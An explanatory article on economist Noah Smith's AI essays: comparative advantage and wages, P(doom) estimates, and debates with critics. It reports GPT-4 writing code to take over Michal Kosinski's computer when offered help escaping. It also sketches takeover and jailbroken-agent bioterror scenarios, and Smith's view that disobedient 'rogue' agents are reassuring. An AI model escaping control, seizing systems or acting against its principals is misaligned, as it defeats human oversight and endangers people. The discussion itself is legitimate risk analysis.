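# Noah Smith's AI writing at Noahpinion: its influence and reception

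## Noah Smith's readership and first AI essays, 2022–2023

Noah Smith is an American economist who writes Noahpinion, a Substack newsletter about economics, technology and politics. He earned a doctorate in economics at the University of Michigan, taught finance as an assistant professor at Stony Brook University, and wrote a column for Bloomberg before the newsletter became his main work. He is not an AI researcher, but since late 2022 he has often written about AI, mostly about whether it will leave people without jobs and whether it could wipe out humanity. For about three years he answered that it would probably do neither. Economists, technologists and people who work on AI safety have argued with him about both questions, and in 2026 he became much more worried about the second.

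### Readership and influence

Smith has an enormous audience for an economist. Liron Shapira said Smith had 441,000 subscribers when introducing him in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!* (2026), an episode of Doom Debates, Shapira's interview show about the danger that AI will destroy humanity. Substack totals usually combine paying readers with people who only get the free emails, so the number is at best a rough guide to how many people read a given post. Smith's AI writing also reaches non-subscribers. For instance, the news site Asia Times reprinted Smith's early 2026 essay *Updated thoughts on AI risk* in full, with permission.

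Smith knows many of the people he writes about. His first long essay on AI had a co-author from OpenAI, and his second shared a meme from a college friend, the technology investor Balaji Srinivasan. In *My thoughts on AI safety*, Smith (2025) called a Christmas-party conversation about the subject "interesting and productive" and said he was surprised to have had one. In October 2026, he announced in *Roundup #90* (2026) that he was joining the Japanese venture-capital firm Coral Capital as a venture partner. He played the job down, saying he would write a few blog posts and introduce the firm to people in the United States to attract American investment to Japan. Coral had helped promote his book on the Japanese economy. The firm's main investment themes include robotics and "physical AI", so the job gives Smith a modest professional link to the industry he comments on.

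All of this is evidence that people read Smith, but there is much less evidence that he has changed what they think or do. Economics papers seldom cite his AI essays. One labour-economics discussion paper on language models at work cites a Noahpinion post, but only as an example in a footnote. No policy document is known to have taken a position on AI from him. Even a link from a well-placed reader may be weak evidence of influence. In March 2023 Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #3*, part of a weekly digest that many people worried about AI follow, linked to Smith's piece on the culture of AI workers in San Francisco and called it "entirely unsurprising in every detail".

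Readers who replied to Smith are easier to find than readers he persuaded. When his tone became more pessimistic in early 2026, enough readers wrote to ask why that he published an essay in response. One commenter on that essay had criticized his AI posts in 2023.

### The essay with roon

Those posts began around the start of December 2022 with *Generative AI*, in which Smith and roon tried to calm fears that AI would make workers obsolete. Roon is the pseudonym of an OpenAI engineer with a large Twitter following, though the essay's introduction refers to OpenAI only as "a prominent AI company". In *AI #4*, Mowshowitz (2023) described roon as "plausibly the spiritual leader" of those who see the dangers of AI and want to build it at full speed anyway.

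Generative AI programs produce text, images or computer code on request. Smith and roon began by arguing that machine tools, software and industrial robots had all caused panics about mass unemployment but had not produced it, because each took over some of the tasks within a job and left the rest to people. In the 1700s, for example, metalworkers hammered metal by hand; two centuries later, they mostly directed machines that did the hammering. To make the argument more precise, Smith and roon borrowed a model from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which a new technology can make workers more productive at what they already do, shift them to different tasks, or create new tasks. Whether workers gain or lose depends on which effect is largest.

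They also made an argument from comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less of other valuable output than anyone else by doing it. As long as computing power is scarce, they wrote, people who want jobs will find them, even if AI can do everything better. Economists began discussing that claim at length in 2024. Mowshowitz gave an early answer from the AI-safety side in *AI #4*, where he quoted an unnamed poster making nearly the same point about scarce chips. He replied that if computing power is scarce, a godlike AI has every reason to put all available atoms to their best use, including the atoms in people.

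Most of the essay is more modest and concerns the tools of 2022. GitHub Copilot suggested the next few lines of code, and a programmer fixed its mistakes. Midjourney turned written descriptions into pictures but tended to get the hands wrong. Smith and roon used cases like these to predict a "sandwich" workflow, in which a person has an idea and writes a prompt, the AI offers a menu of options, and the person picks one and edits it. Smith expected to write this way himself, typing bullet points, having an AI turn them into prose in his own style, and then revising the result.

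Within a few months, the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang published an experiment in which they gave writing tasks to 444 college-educated professionals and let a random half use ChatGPT. As Mowshowitz reported in *AI #3*, people had been spending about half their time on a rough draft and a quarter on editing. With ChatGPT, the share spent on drafting fell by more than half and the share spent on editing more than doubled, which matches the sandwich workflow almost exactly. They also worked faster and produced better text. But Noy and Zhang concluded that ChatGPT mostly substituted for workers' effort and did little to complement their skills, whereas in the forecast, wages were protected because AI would complement those skills. Two weeks later, only a third of the group that had used ChatGPT was using it on the job, which Mowshowitz took as a sign that the test had been a poor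 match for real work.

Alberto Romero (2022) published a reply to the essay in *Generative AI* within weeks. He called it thought-provoking and eloquent, but put his objection in a subtitle, "My Enhancement, Your Replacement". A tool that makes one illustrator three times as fast may leave two others without commissions, and the sandwich workflow does not determine how many people each employer will still want to do the prompting and editing. Smith and roon had allowed that some people might lose out. They had also said that they could not rule out a future AI that beat people at everything, and limited their forecast to the near term. That caution was wise, given that by early 2026 Smith expected that keeping people in the loop would "eventually prove un-economical" wherever data is plentiful, results are easy to check and nothing physical slows the work down.

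### The AI-safety community and P(doom)

Roon's colleagues worried about unemployment, while the AI-safety community worried about extinction. This community is a loose network of researchers, writers and campaigners who work on preventing catastrophic harm from AI. It is largely concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task. It fears that people will fail to give such a system the goals they intend, and that the system will pursue its own at their expense. The stock example is a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips and which uses up the Earth's resources to do it. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, says that this sounds like science fiction but that "these people are serious". Its list of them includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made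 modern AI possible. The most insistent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that a superintelligence would very probably kill everyone.

People in this debate often ask one another for a "P(doom)", an estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The answer depends on how "doom" is defined. Smith told Shapira in December 2025 that he put the risk of total extinction at 0.1%, and said later that he might have answered 1% for the collapse of civilization.

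Estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI varied widely in March 2023. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2%. Mowshowitz and the blogger Scott Alexander both put the risk at least ten times higher. In *AI #3*, Mowshowitz discussed Aaronson's estimate and cited a survey of AI experts by Katja Grace with a median of 5 to 10%. He thought the benefits of going ahead would justify a 1% risk, but that at 10% it would be better to wait until the odds improved.

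### "It's just a chatbot, dude"

In *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race*, Smith (2023) challenged the AI-safety community. A large language model, or LLM, is a program that learns to predict text from a large amount of writing, and ChatGPT had made the technology famous after its release in November 2022. Smith argued that there was "no plausible mechanism" by which such a program could end humanity, but he did not put a number on the risk.

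Smith began by separating LLMs from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do everything a human mind can. When we meet a stranger who talks well, we assume they have the rest of human intelligence too, because in people the two always go together. Smith compared this to the old gag in which we see a fake hand in a sleeve and assume there is an arm. LLMs at the time could not do physics or play Go, and they did nothing until somebody typed to them. Yudkowsky had sketched a disaster in which AIs steal money from a bank, order proteins from an unsuspecting laboratory, and pay someone to release the resulting germ. Smith wrote that an LLM could not do most of that unless engineers built and trained it to.

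Then he came at the question from the other end and listed the ways the human race could die fairly quickly:

- nuclear war
- bioweapons
- other weapons or disasters on that scale, such as an asteroid strike
- mass suicide
- extermination by robots
- a major environmental catastrophe

For each he asked what an LLM could contribute. He argued that it could not fire missiles, because it only produces text and no sensible person would connect that text to a launch system. If someone did give a computer that power, it would be a different kind of program, so LLMs did not add to the risk. He thought robots do not act by reading text either. An LLM could therefore contribute only through the people who read its output, by teaching them how to cause a catastrophe or persuading them to cause one.

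Smith was not very worried that an LLM would teach terrorists about weapons, because its information came from the web, books or papers, where a determined terrorist could also find it. A chatbot might halve the search time, but it might also make up information that got the terrorist killed. On persuasion, he argued that cults, despots and depression already drive people to terrible acts. If safeguards on weapons cannot stop such people, they will fail sooner or later with or without AI, so the remedy is to strengthen them. A rogue chatbot would also have to attempt human extinction almost at once, since any smaller attack would put people on their guard.

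In the persuasion step, "it makes no difference" does not follow from "sooner or later". A safeguard that fails once in a thousand attempts may last for centuries if attempts are rare, but for much less time if a machine can make millions of them. The teaching step has a similar gap, because a published method is of little use to someone who cannot carry it out, and a patient tutor can help that person in a way a search engine cannot.

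No prominent AI-safety writer seems to have answered the essay by name. The direct objections came from readers in the comments. The most common was that Smith had argued against a position "basically no one" in the field held, because the worry was about where LLMs were leading and about companies racing to get there. Smith had already partly conceded this, writing that Yudkowsky would not call the current products superintelligences and that AGI, if it ever arrived, "might kill us". He and these readers mainly disagreed about whether LLMs were a step towards AGI at all. Smith doubted it, and told one commenter that the two were different in kind.

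The more damaging objection challenged the premise that an LLM only talks. Mowshowitz made it that same week in reply to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had used a similar argument. In *AI #3*, Mowshowitz expanded his running list of bad arguments about AI risk to include the claim that a language model merely outputs words. He wrote that words can persuade people, which is "quite enough on its own", and that they can also be code that runs or instructions to a website.

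Smith already knew of evidence for this objection. Three months earlier, he and roon had praised Copilot, a language model that writes working code. He was also wrong about robots. In 2022 Google had shown a system called SayCan, in which a language model chose a robot's next steps, and it published a more capable successor, PaLM-E, within days of his essay. Then on March 14 OpenAI released GPT-4. When the psychologist Michal Kosinski asked it whether it needed help escaping, it responded with a request for its own documentation and wrote a program for taking over his computer. The program worked after Kosinski ran it and sent back the errors. Mowshowitz, who reported the episode in *AI #4*, acknowledged that Kosinski had led the model to some extent, and the episode is weak evidence that GPT-4 wanted anything. But GPT-4 had produced text that took effect through a computer rather than a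 human reader. Smith's 2023 argument did not account for this, and in 2026 he called overlooking it "a big miss".

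## The dispute over comparative advantage and jobs, 2024–2026

Smith's 2023 argument about extinction relied on things that language models could not do. He made his main argument about jobs a year later in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024), where he accepted that AI may one day be better than people at every conceivable task. Even then, he wrote, it was possible and "perhaps even likely" that the vast majority of people would have well-paid work, much of it similar to the jobs of 2024. Technologists who heard this from him tended to assume that he had not grasped how good AI would get, a complaint that fits the 2023 essay but not this one. The more serious replies are about how cheaply companies will be able to make more AI, and what people would earn if it became very cheap.

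### The doctor and the engineer

Smith expanded the comparative advantage argument that he and roon had made in 2022 and reused their example, which came from an economics textbook. Marc, a venture capitalist, types faster than his secretary but still employs the secretary to type, because an hour he spends typing is an hour he does not spend on deals. Giving up those deals makes the opportunity cost of typing much higher for Marc than for his secretary.

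This works because there is only one Marc. Smith calls this a "producer-specific constraint", a limit on one producer but not the other. He thought the constraint on AI was compute, which every use of AI requires but human brains and muscles do not.

In Smith's example, a gigaflop of compute (his stand-in for one unit of computing power) can produce $1,000 of value by running an AI doctor for a one-hour appointment, while a human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. The same gigaflop could produce $2,000 if the AI worked as an electrical engineer. If the human sees the patient and the AI does the engineering, they produce $2,200 together. If the AI sees the patient, they produce $1,000 plus whatever the human can produce elsewhere, which Smith assumed was less than $200. The human therefore keeps the appointment, even though the AI would produce five times as much value from it.

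Smith expected such jobs to pay well because AI would make everyone else so rich. He wrote that if economic output reached $10 million per person, rich people would readily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 to see a doctor.

The example shows who should see the patient, but not what the doctor earns. If five hours of her work can replace one hour of the AI's (an assumption that is not in the essay), a hospital could replace an hour of her time by renting a fifth of the gigaflop, so it would never pay her more than a fifth of the gigaflop's price. If the gigaflop rents for $2,000, the cap on her pay is $400, which makes no difference because her hour is worth only $200. Once the price drops below $1,000, the cap falls below $200 and limits her pay. At $50 she earns at most $10, even though she still has a comparative advantage in medicine.

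Compute could become that cheap even if some of it still did engineering jobs worth $2,000 an hour, because its price depends on the least valuable job that anyone uses it for. There is only so much engineering worth that much. After companies have built enough chips to do all of it, the next chips go to jobs worth $1,500 an hour, then $1,000, and eventually $50. Whether people are well paid in Smith's world therefore depends on whether compute stays scarce relative to the valuable things it can do.

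A commenter named Johannes Hoefler made a version of this objection, asking what would be left of the argument if AI became exponentially cheaper, as microchips and solar panels had. Smith replied in an update, which he kept when he republished *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026: "You can't just keep naming bigger and bigger numbers until my argument goes away." He wrote that Hoefler was confusing the resources needed to run AI with its opportunity cost. He argued that more AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more from AI, so the value of AI's best uses rises "without limit".

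Smith was right that abundance does not eliminate comparative advantage. But demand for AI also has to keep up with the supply of chips for wages to stay high, and he asserts this in the update without showing it. The history of computing is not encouraging, because the price of any given calculation has collapsed since 1970 even though the world has become much richer and spends far more on computers.

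The blogger Kevin Drum, who also replied to Smith by name, expected compute to grow until a fraction of a percent of it could do everything people do. *Will AI take all the jobs?* (2024), a post on the blog Angry Bear, presented both arguments. Drum called Smith's a "nice argument" but did not believe voters would condemn themselves to drudgery so that the last sliver of compute could do something slightly better. He thought an extra 1% of GDP would not persuade them. This misses part of Smith's point, since employers would hire people wherever they were cheaper, without anyone having to vote for it. But if such a small share of the world's compute could replace all human work, that work would not be worth much compared with everything else.

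### Energy, land and a single regulation

The essay itself contains a large exception, because comparative advantage protects people only if AI is limited by something they do not need, such as compute rather than energy. If companies could make as much compute as they liked by using more energy, Smith wrote, "it could make economic sense to starve human beings" to generate more AI. The owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until most people could not afford fuel, electricity or even food. He cited cases in which markets had sent local resources to richer people far away, including cash-crop cultivation thought to have worsened a famine in India in the late 1800s.

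He did not expect this to happen. He thought most governments would limit AI's use of energy or tax its owners, and that they might not have to. He cited Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a semiconductor factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have not risen that fast, so something other than energy must be making compute hard to produce.

Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur whose start-up became Google Docs, doubted that this bottleneck would last. His *Conversation with Noah Smith* contains the emails the two men exchanged between March 21 and 28, 2024. In them, he asked Smith to imagine a planetary overlord who cares only about material wealth. The overlord would put every spare resource into "fabs fabs fabs", along with the solar panels and mining robots to supply them. Farmland could hold solar panels, and the materials that maintain houses could go into robots.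 Newman argued that although compute may be scarce at any given moment, feeding inefficient human workers looks short-sighted when the same resources could make compute less scarce next year.

Smith replied that this would depend on technology and that he did not know whether it would happen. Newman also asked about Rock's Law, and whether companies would just build more of the previous kind of fab if the newest kind became too expensive. Smith answered, "Yep." This conceded a good deal, because Rock's Law was the essay's main evidence that compute would stay scarce by itself, and a rising cost per fab does not limit the number of older fabs.

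By the end of the week they had agreed on four points:

- If some natural limit stops people from turning resources into ever more AI, there should be plenty of work.
- A limit on the energy that goes to data centers would have the same effect.
- Governments could instead share out the wealth, for example by nationalizing natural resources, and then people would not need jobs.
- If none of these things happens, a potentially large part of the population will become poor.

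Smith added that the fourth point applied only if AI replaced all human skills. Newman said he did not expect a natural limit in practice, so he thought the outcome depended entirely on policy.

Smith had told The New York Times much the same thing. MIT's *Will A.I. Take All Our Jobs?* (2024), a notice about Peter Coy's newsletter of March 22, says that Coy interviewed the economists David Autor, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Coy also emailed Smith, who answered that a limit on the fraction of energy that can go to data centers would be enough to protect jobs, without "a thicket of job-specific regulations".

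Mowshowitz quoted that email in *AI #57* (2024). He had already criticized the essay, and Smith had complained on Twitter that Mowshowitz's tone was too aggressive. Mowshowitz did not accept the complaint, but after reading the email he wrote that he and Smith were "centrally in agreement", at least in principle, that people could keep their jobs if governments limited the compute available for running capable AI.

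Mowshowitz thought limiting compute was a bad way to protect jobs. He argued that the limit would have to make compute orders of magnitude more expensive than it was in 2024, and that governments would have to enforce it everywhere. Many useful things that run on computers would also become much more expensive. He wanted governments to limit the size of the training runs that produce the most advanced models instead, arguing that this would restrict freedom less, be easier to agree on, and also prevent the AI that might kill everyone. Yudkowsky, whom he quoted, called Smith's reasoning "locally valid as a matter of economics" but said that a superintelligence could simply kill people illegally.

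Mowshowitz's objection about cost is strong but incomplete. In the illustration above, a cap that protected the doctor's pay would have to keep the price of a gigaflop well above $50, and everyone who used AI would pay that higher price. But a cap on data centers' energy would also leave more energy for everyone else, which would keep food and heating cheaper. People could then live on a lower wage, so the price of compute might not have to rise as far as he feared. Neither he nor Smith tried to work out how tight the cap would have to be.

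### Subsistence and horses

Other critics made similar objections without writing about Smith. In *On comparative advantage and AGI*, Charles Dillon responded to an online tool by Séb Krier of Google DeepMind that showed how people and AI could divide tasks. Dillon accepted that the tool was correct, but wrote that comparative advantage determines who should do which task to maximize output, not what anyone gets paid. About a billion people in Africa cannot afford a healthy diet, although each of them has a comparative advantage in something. In rich countries, the market wage of some people with cognitive disabilities is far below the legal minimum. Dillon argued that everyone would be in that position next to a sufficiently capable AI, and that if companies could add AI workers cheaply enough, the market wage for human labor should in theory approach zero. *Why I'm worried about job loss*,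 a reply to the writer David Oks, also points out that people could keep their comparative advantage while wages collapsed.

Some critics go further and say that comparative advantage would not apply to advanced AI at all. When a commenter suggested this to Dillon, he replied that comparative advantage almost always applies but is a distraction, because wages can fall to zero anyway. His objection is better than theirs, but it counts more against the title of Smith's essay than against the whole text, in which Smith also described people who could not afford to eat.

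Smith and Dillon both used horses to make the point. Horses were still relatively good at pulling things after the motor vehicle arrived. But Smith noted that they took up urban land and people's time, which had both become more valuable in other uses. According to Dillon, the world has 40% fewer horses than in 1890, and Europe has 90% fewer.

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technology, has given the fullest reply to this comparison, though he was defending his own post, *AGI will not make labor worthless*, rather than Smith's. In a follow-up in early 2025, he argued that engines were almost perfect substitutes for horses. One engine replaced about the same number of horses at every task, whether pulling a plough or a carriage, so horses had nothing to specialize in. AI's lead over people, he said, is much more uneven. If an AI could do the work of a thousand programmers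 but only two economists, each extra human economist would free AI for programming, where it is far more useful.

Tabarrok admitted that this did not guarantee good wages, because people might produce more of something while its price fell even faster. But he thought people had other advantages over horses, since they can use new technology, own the AIs, and will spend much of the income on things that other people make or do. He worried most about AI whose intelligence stalled while robots improved quickly, because machines might then match people at most jobs without making society much richer.

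His critics answered that engines were not equally good at everything horses did. Horses could steer themselves, find their own food and heal, but people replaced them anyway. One commenter blamed mass production, estimating that it takes about 20 years and $300,000 to produce a new human worker and about 20 minutes to start up another AI. A commenter on Tabarrok's first post wrote that if AI cost less than keeping a person alive, people would have a comparative advantage "only in theory", because it would make more sense to spend the money on more AI.

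The critics have the stronger argument about the price of compute. Uneven abilities help people, because they can move to the work AI does worst. In the illustration, a person who found a job where an hour of her work was worth half an hour of the AI's could earn up to $25 instead of $10 when compute costs $50. That is still very little if she has to compete with data centers for energy and land. Tabarrok's point about ownership is stronger, but it concerns income from capital, and many people own very little capital.

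### Economists' models

Smith pointed readers to "Scenarios for the Transition to AGI", a formal treatment of these questions by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. By his account, machines in the model take over one task after another while people move into the ones that remain. As long as production needs people for something, more machines make that human work more valuable. In some scenarios a few tasks always remain, and wages rise indefinitely. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage*, an article sympathetic to Smith's argument, gives a present-day example. Algorithms now read chest X-rays better than radiologists, but a radiologist still has to talk to the patient and decide whether to act on an abnormality.

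In the model Smith recommended, wages collapse suddenly, though not to zero, when machines take over the last task. This happens because people stop supplying something the machines lack and become a poor substitute for another machine. Smith took comfort in wages staying above zero, writing that "we'll never become obsolete". But his essay is about the world after the last task has gone, in which AI is better at everything. The model's wage collapse therefore comes at the start of the situation his title describes as full of high-paying jobs.

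*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) summarizes a newer model by Restrepo in which AI can do any human task if it has enough compute, and eventually does all the work that growth depends on. Wages then converge to the cost of the compute needed to replicate a person's work. The same cost caps wages in the doctor illustration, but in this model it is what people actually earn. Labor's share of the economy falls towards zero as compute expands.

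If replicating a person's work stayed expensive, workers could have a tiny share of the economy and still be better off than now, because 1% of an economy a hundred times larger is more than 60% of today's. So Restrepo's result does not contradict Smith's optimistic scenario, but it makes that scenario depend on the cost of compute.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* also changes Restrepo's assumption that all kinds of work take the same amount of computation to automate. Walking around and handling objects, which people find easy, often takes far more computation than mathematics. If essential physical work needs enough compute relative to the supply, people will keep doing it for a long time and labor will keep a share of income. They will do it forever only if the work is impossible to automate or if total compute is bounded, a condition very close to Smith's.

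The researcher Matthew Barnett used a simpler model in which AI workers are perfect substitutes for people. Adding billions of them lowers wages because each worker has less equipment and land. Wages can recover as people build more factories and machines, but this may take a long time. Barnett also thought that AI might speed up innovation enough to outweigh the damage to wages. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites his estimate of roughly a 33% chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and 67% within a century. Such a model does not produce probabilities, so the figures are best read as Barnett's judgement.

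### The 2026 repost

When Smith republished the essay in 2026, he added an introduction saying that most people had misread it as a promise of good jobs for everyone, however capable AI became. He wrote that he had said only that such jobs were possible, and that one reason to expect them was a limit that applied to AI but not to people.

This is fair to the second half of the essay, which has a section headed "'Possible' doesn't mean 'guaranteed'". But readers had some reason to take the essay for a confident forecast, because Smith also wrote in the 2024 text that good jobs were "perhaps even likely", and in its updates he told critics that no amount of cheap AI could defeat the argument.

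Smith's policy conclusion changed more than his economics did. In 2024 he called it "an open question" whether governments would need to step in at all. By 2026 he described the post as a case for "some sort of limitation on data centers", perhaps milder than the hard cap Senator Bernie Sanders wanted. He now wrote that the real economic danger was that AI would "gobble up all the land and energy" and leave too little for people.

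Smith wrote that a shortage of compute and a restriction on data centers' land and energy "boil down to the same thing". They may have the same effect on wages, but a shortage would protect workers without anyone's agreement. A restriction would have to pass into law and survive pressure from companies that would profit greatly from building more data centers, including in countries without the limit.

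## Smith's rising estimate of AI risk, December 2025 to spring 2026

In *My thoughts on AI safety*, published on December 15, 2025, Smith accepted that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity, though in 2023 he had claimed there was no plausible way for AI to kill everyone. He compared people trying to predict a superintelligence's behavior to ants wondering, five million years ago, what humans would do to their anthills. But he was "not very afraid" of it. Three months later he said people should be more scared of AI than they were, though mostly because of what other people might do with it.

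### Why a superintelligence might leave people alone

Smith disagreed with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody should build a superintelligence. He wrote that nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and even video games might conceivably wipe out humanity too, and that people who feared every such possibility would still be hunter-gatherers. This is a good answer to anyone who would ban a technology over any conceivable risk, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, so they can oppose it without opposing every technology that carries some risk.

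Smith's main reason for optimism was that smarter people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful, and he expected the same of smarter AI. He repeated this argument two months later in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*. He argued that by the time an AI could run the physical world on its own, it would understand that peaceful coexistence was a better long-term bet than genocide. He also expected many superintelligences rather than one.

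Coexistence has to benefit the AI, but Smith thought an AI could safely do without people once it controlled mining, chipmaking and robot manufacturing. People would then have little to bargain with. They might still have a comparative advantage in some tasks, but as Smith acknowledges in his writing on jobs, that does not stop a richer party from taking the land and energy they live on. He compared a robot takeover to the European conquest of Native American societies, in which the richer side was not peaceful towards the weaker one.

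Smith first debated AI risk with Shapira on *Doom Debates*, in an episode recorded in December 2025 and released on January 5, 2026. They disagreed about whether an AI that nobody had built to be good would make itself good, or at least harmless. Smith thought it probably would, while Shapira thought it would have no reason to.

Part of the debate was about reflective stability, a mind's tendency to keep its goals when it examines them. Suppose an AI wants only to make paper clips and considers rewriting itself to care about people. It can predict that the new version would make fewer paper clips, so by its current standards the change would be a mistake. A very intelligent AI would be better at seeing this and at preventing anyone else from making the change. On this view, people who become gentler as they grow wiser are a poor guide to how such an AI would behave, because they cared about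 others to begin with.

Shapira's objection is strong against the idea that intelligence alone makes an AI kind. It is weaker against the AI that companies are trying to make, which learns from human writing and is then trained to be helpful and honest. Such an AI might start out with some concern for people, which reflective stability would help preserve. But human survival would then depend on the training having worked, whereas Smith had hoped that intelligence would be enough.

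### What Smith thought he had missed

In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, published on February 13, Smith (2026) wrote that people would spend the rest of their lives "sleeping next to a tiger". He was struck by AI agents, which could work on longer and longer tasks and were taking over much of software engineering. People described the program they wanted and the agent wrote it, a practice called vibe-coding.

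When readers asked why he had become so gloomy, Smith explained in *Updated thoughts on AI risk* that he had been in a bad mood because his pet rabbit was ill. He had always expected something smarter to replace humanity eventually, and he still hoped for a future like the one in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, where AIs run civilization and look after people. He found this prospect a little sad but not terrifying. But he had also, for reasons unrelated to his mood, become much more worried than in 2023 that AI would lead to people being killed.

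He attributed the change to AI coding. His 2023 essay had treated a language model as something that talks to people, but he now wrote that this describes a chatbot, which is only one use of a language model. Code is also a language, and in some ways it is easier to learn because a computer can check whether a program works.

In his defense, Smith pointed out that Yudkowsky's disaster scenario from 2022 also involved AI showing people how to make something deadly. The comparison does not help him much, because the AI in that scenario acts like an agent. It orders the proteins itself, and the person who mixes them does not know what they are making. In 2023 Smith had objected that a language model would do such things only if engineers built it to, which they later did.

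### Robots, tractors and viruses

Smith still thought a robot uprising was a long way off, because robots were clumsy, AI lacked the long-term memory to survive on its own, and it would need people to act for it in the physical world for years.

He was more worried about starvation, which was missing from the list of ways to die in his 2023 essay. Nearly all farm machinery in rich countries runs on software, and he expected AI to write all of that software soon. An AI could then shut down tractors and food-processing plants with a malicious update, and after ten years of vibe-coding there might be too few human programmers left to fix them. He cited an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which software developers learned an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Those who had AI help scored 17% lower on a quiz about what they had just done. The experiment shows that people can finish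 a task with AI without learning much from it, but not that a whole society would forget how to program. A commenter on Noahpinion noted that schools still teach arithmetic decades after calculators made it unnecessary for most jobs. Smith himself did not put starvation at the top of his list, because no company has a monopoly on AI and people could probably ask another company's AI to repair the damage.

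Smith ranked a man-made plague as the top risk. In his scenario, a terrorist tricks an AI into ignoring its safeguards and has it design 100 viruses. Each is ten times as contagious as Covid, kills 90% of the people it infects and takes a long time to cause symptoms. The AI then writes a program that breaks into every automated virology lab in the world, makes the viruses and releases them.

Smith said he did not know whether this was possible. He asked GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. Its answer was that AI could not yet replace laboratory testing and that one or a few "good enough" viruses were a more realistic worry than a hundred. It rated a catastrophe caused by one compromised lab as unlikely but "not negligible". Its safeguards soon stopped the conversation, which Smith found encouraging.

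Several readers had doubts about the biology. One pointed out that a virus has to do many things right in order to spread, so its designer would have to solve most of the problems in a real laboratory. Another did not see why AI could make a dangerous virus much sooner than a biologist using the same tools. Someone replied that almost nobody now has the knowledge, the equipment and the wish to kill everyone, and that AI would remove this barrier. This is the best argument for Smith's fear, because it only requires AI to give more people the skills that experts already have, and a few of those people may be murderous. In response, a reader asked whether it was so hard for someone determined to end humanity to get a biology doctorate and join a virology lab.

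### The genie and the god

Smith explained why this frightened him more than a superintelligence in a second debate with Shapira, which Play Podcasts' *Doom Debates!* page dates to March 17, 2026. He expected AI to develop from a chatbot into a genie and then into a god. A genie is extremely capable and can work alone for a long time, but it pursues only the goals its user gives it, while a god has stable goals of its own. Smith said the genie is more dangerous because gods have little reason to kill people and some people do want to kill others.

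In the disaster Smith considered most likely, a teenager whose crush has rejected him decides that the human race should die. He tells his jailbroken AI agents to set up a shell company and order modified coronaviruses from a lab, which may itself be run by agents. He then spreads the viruses in public places. Smith thought the next most likely disaster was an agent misunderstanding a harmless instruction and doing something similar by accident.

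Smith had been surprised that agents remained so obedient as they became more powerful. He had expected them to start wandering off task or refusing orders, which would have limited what people could do with them. He worries that engineers will succeed in making a powerful AI do as it is told and that the wrong person will then give it orders, which is almost the reverse of the AI-safety community's usual fear.

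It also led him to say that his P(doom) falls when he hears about AI agents going rogue, because an agent that sometimes disobeys might refuse to help a murderer. He compared such an agent to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. He also argued that small accidents alert people to the danger before a big one happens. Governments did not closely monitor fertilizer sales, he said, until Timothy McVeigh used fertilizer in the Oklahoma City bombing.

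However, an agent that strays from its instructions could just as well cause the accidental disaster that Smith ranked second. Rogue behavior is good news only if he is right that malicious users are the bigger danger, and if people respond to the warnings.

Shapira asked why Smith worried about something as ordinary as a virus when they both thought AI could become godlike. Smith answered that new technologies tend to be most dangerous early on. Industrial weapons killed tens of millions of people in the first half of the twentieth century, and the nuclear powers built enormous arsenals before cutting them back. Shapira doubted that superintelligence would follow the same pattern. The examples are also a biased sample, since people can only look back on technologies they survived.

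Apart from Shapira, no prominent AI-safety writer seems to have published a full response to Smith's change of mind. The most useful reply came from the Noahpinion commenter who had criticized his AI posts in 2023. This reader welcomed the new essay and added another danger, that whoever controls an obedient AI, such as the head of an AI company, could use it to seize power. Keeping the best agents from the public would make it harder for a teenager to misuse them, but it would leave them with the few people best placed to become dictators.

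### How much the number rose

The title of the second debate announced that Smith's P(doom) had risen tenfold. The figures he gave Shapira refer to different events:

| Danger | December 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence causes human extinction | 0.1% | About the same |
| A superintelligence causes civilization to collapse | Perhaps 1%, by his later recollection | About the same |
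| A genie-like AI causes collapse or extinction | No figure given | About 10% |

The tenfold rise comes from comparing 10% with the 1% in the middle row, which Smith gave only in March, in retrospect. It would be misleading to call the rise a hundredfold by starting from the 0.1% he gave in December, because that figure covered only extinction and the new one includes disasters with survivors. Smith did not give a new figure for extinction alone. Shapira suggested a 5% chance of a collapse from which civilization never recovers, and Smith said he did not know enough to give a useful number.

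Then Shapira asked what Smith would have said a year earlier about the danger he now put at 10%. "Probably about ten percent," Smith answered. Shapira said he had thought they were announcing a big update. Smith replied that Shapira was not good at asking about conditional probabilities, and that he himself would have said 10% in 2025 if someone had shown him what the agents of 2026 would be like. A few minutes later, Smith agreed that his overall figure had risen about tenfold.

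His explanation makes sense, but it changes what the headline means. The tenfold increase came mainly from AI bioterrorism, a danger that his earlier figures largely left out. His estimate of the risk from the superintelligence that Shapira fears had barely moved. Smith was already worried about bioterrorism, which he called "still" his top worry in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, but he had come to believe that agents would be powerful and obedient enough to make it likely.

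The 10% rests on weak evidence. Smith asked several leading AI models for an estimate, and they began at about 1.5%. He then "badgered" them with reasons to be more pessimistic until their estimates reached about 10% and stopped rising. Chatbots tend to give way to persistent users, and Smith pushed only for higher estimates. Equally persistent arguments for optimism might well have brought the figure below 1.5%. Smith suspected that the models tended to avoid saying AI would kill people, which might justify pushing for a higher estimate, but not for 10% in particular.

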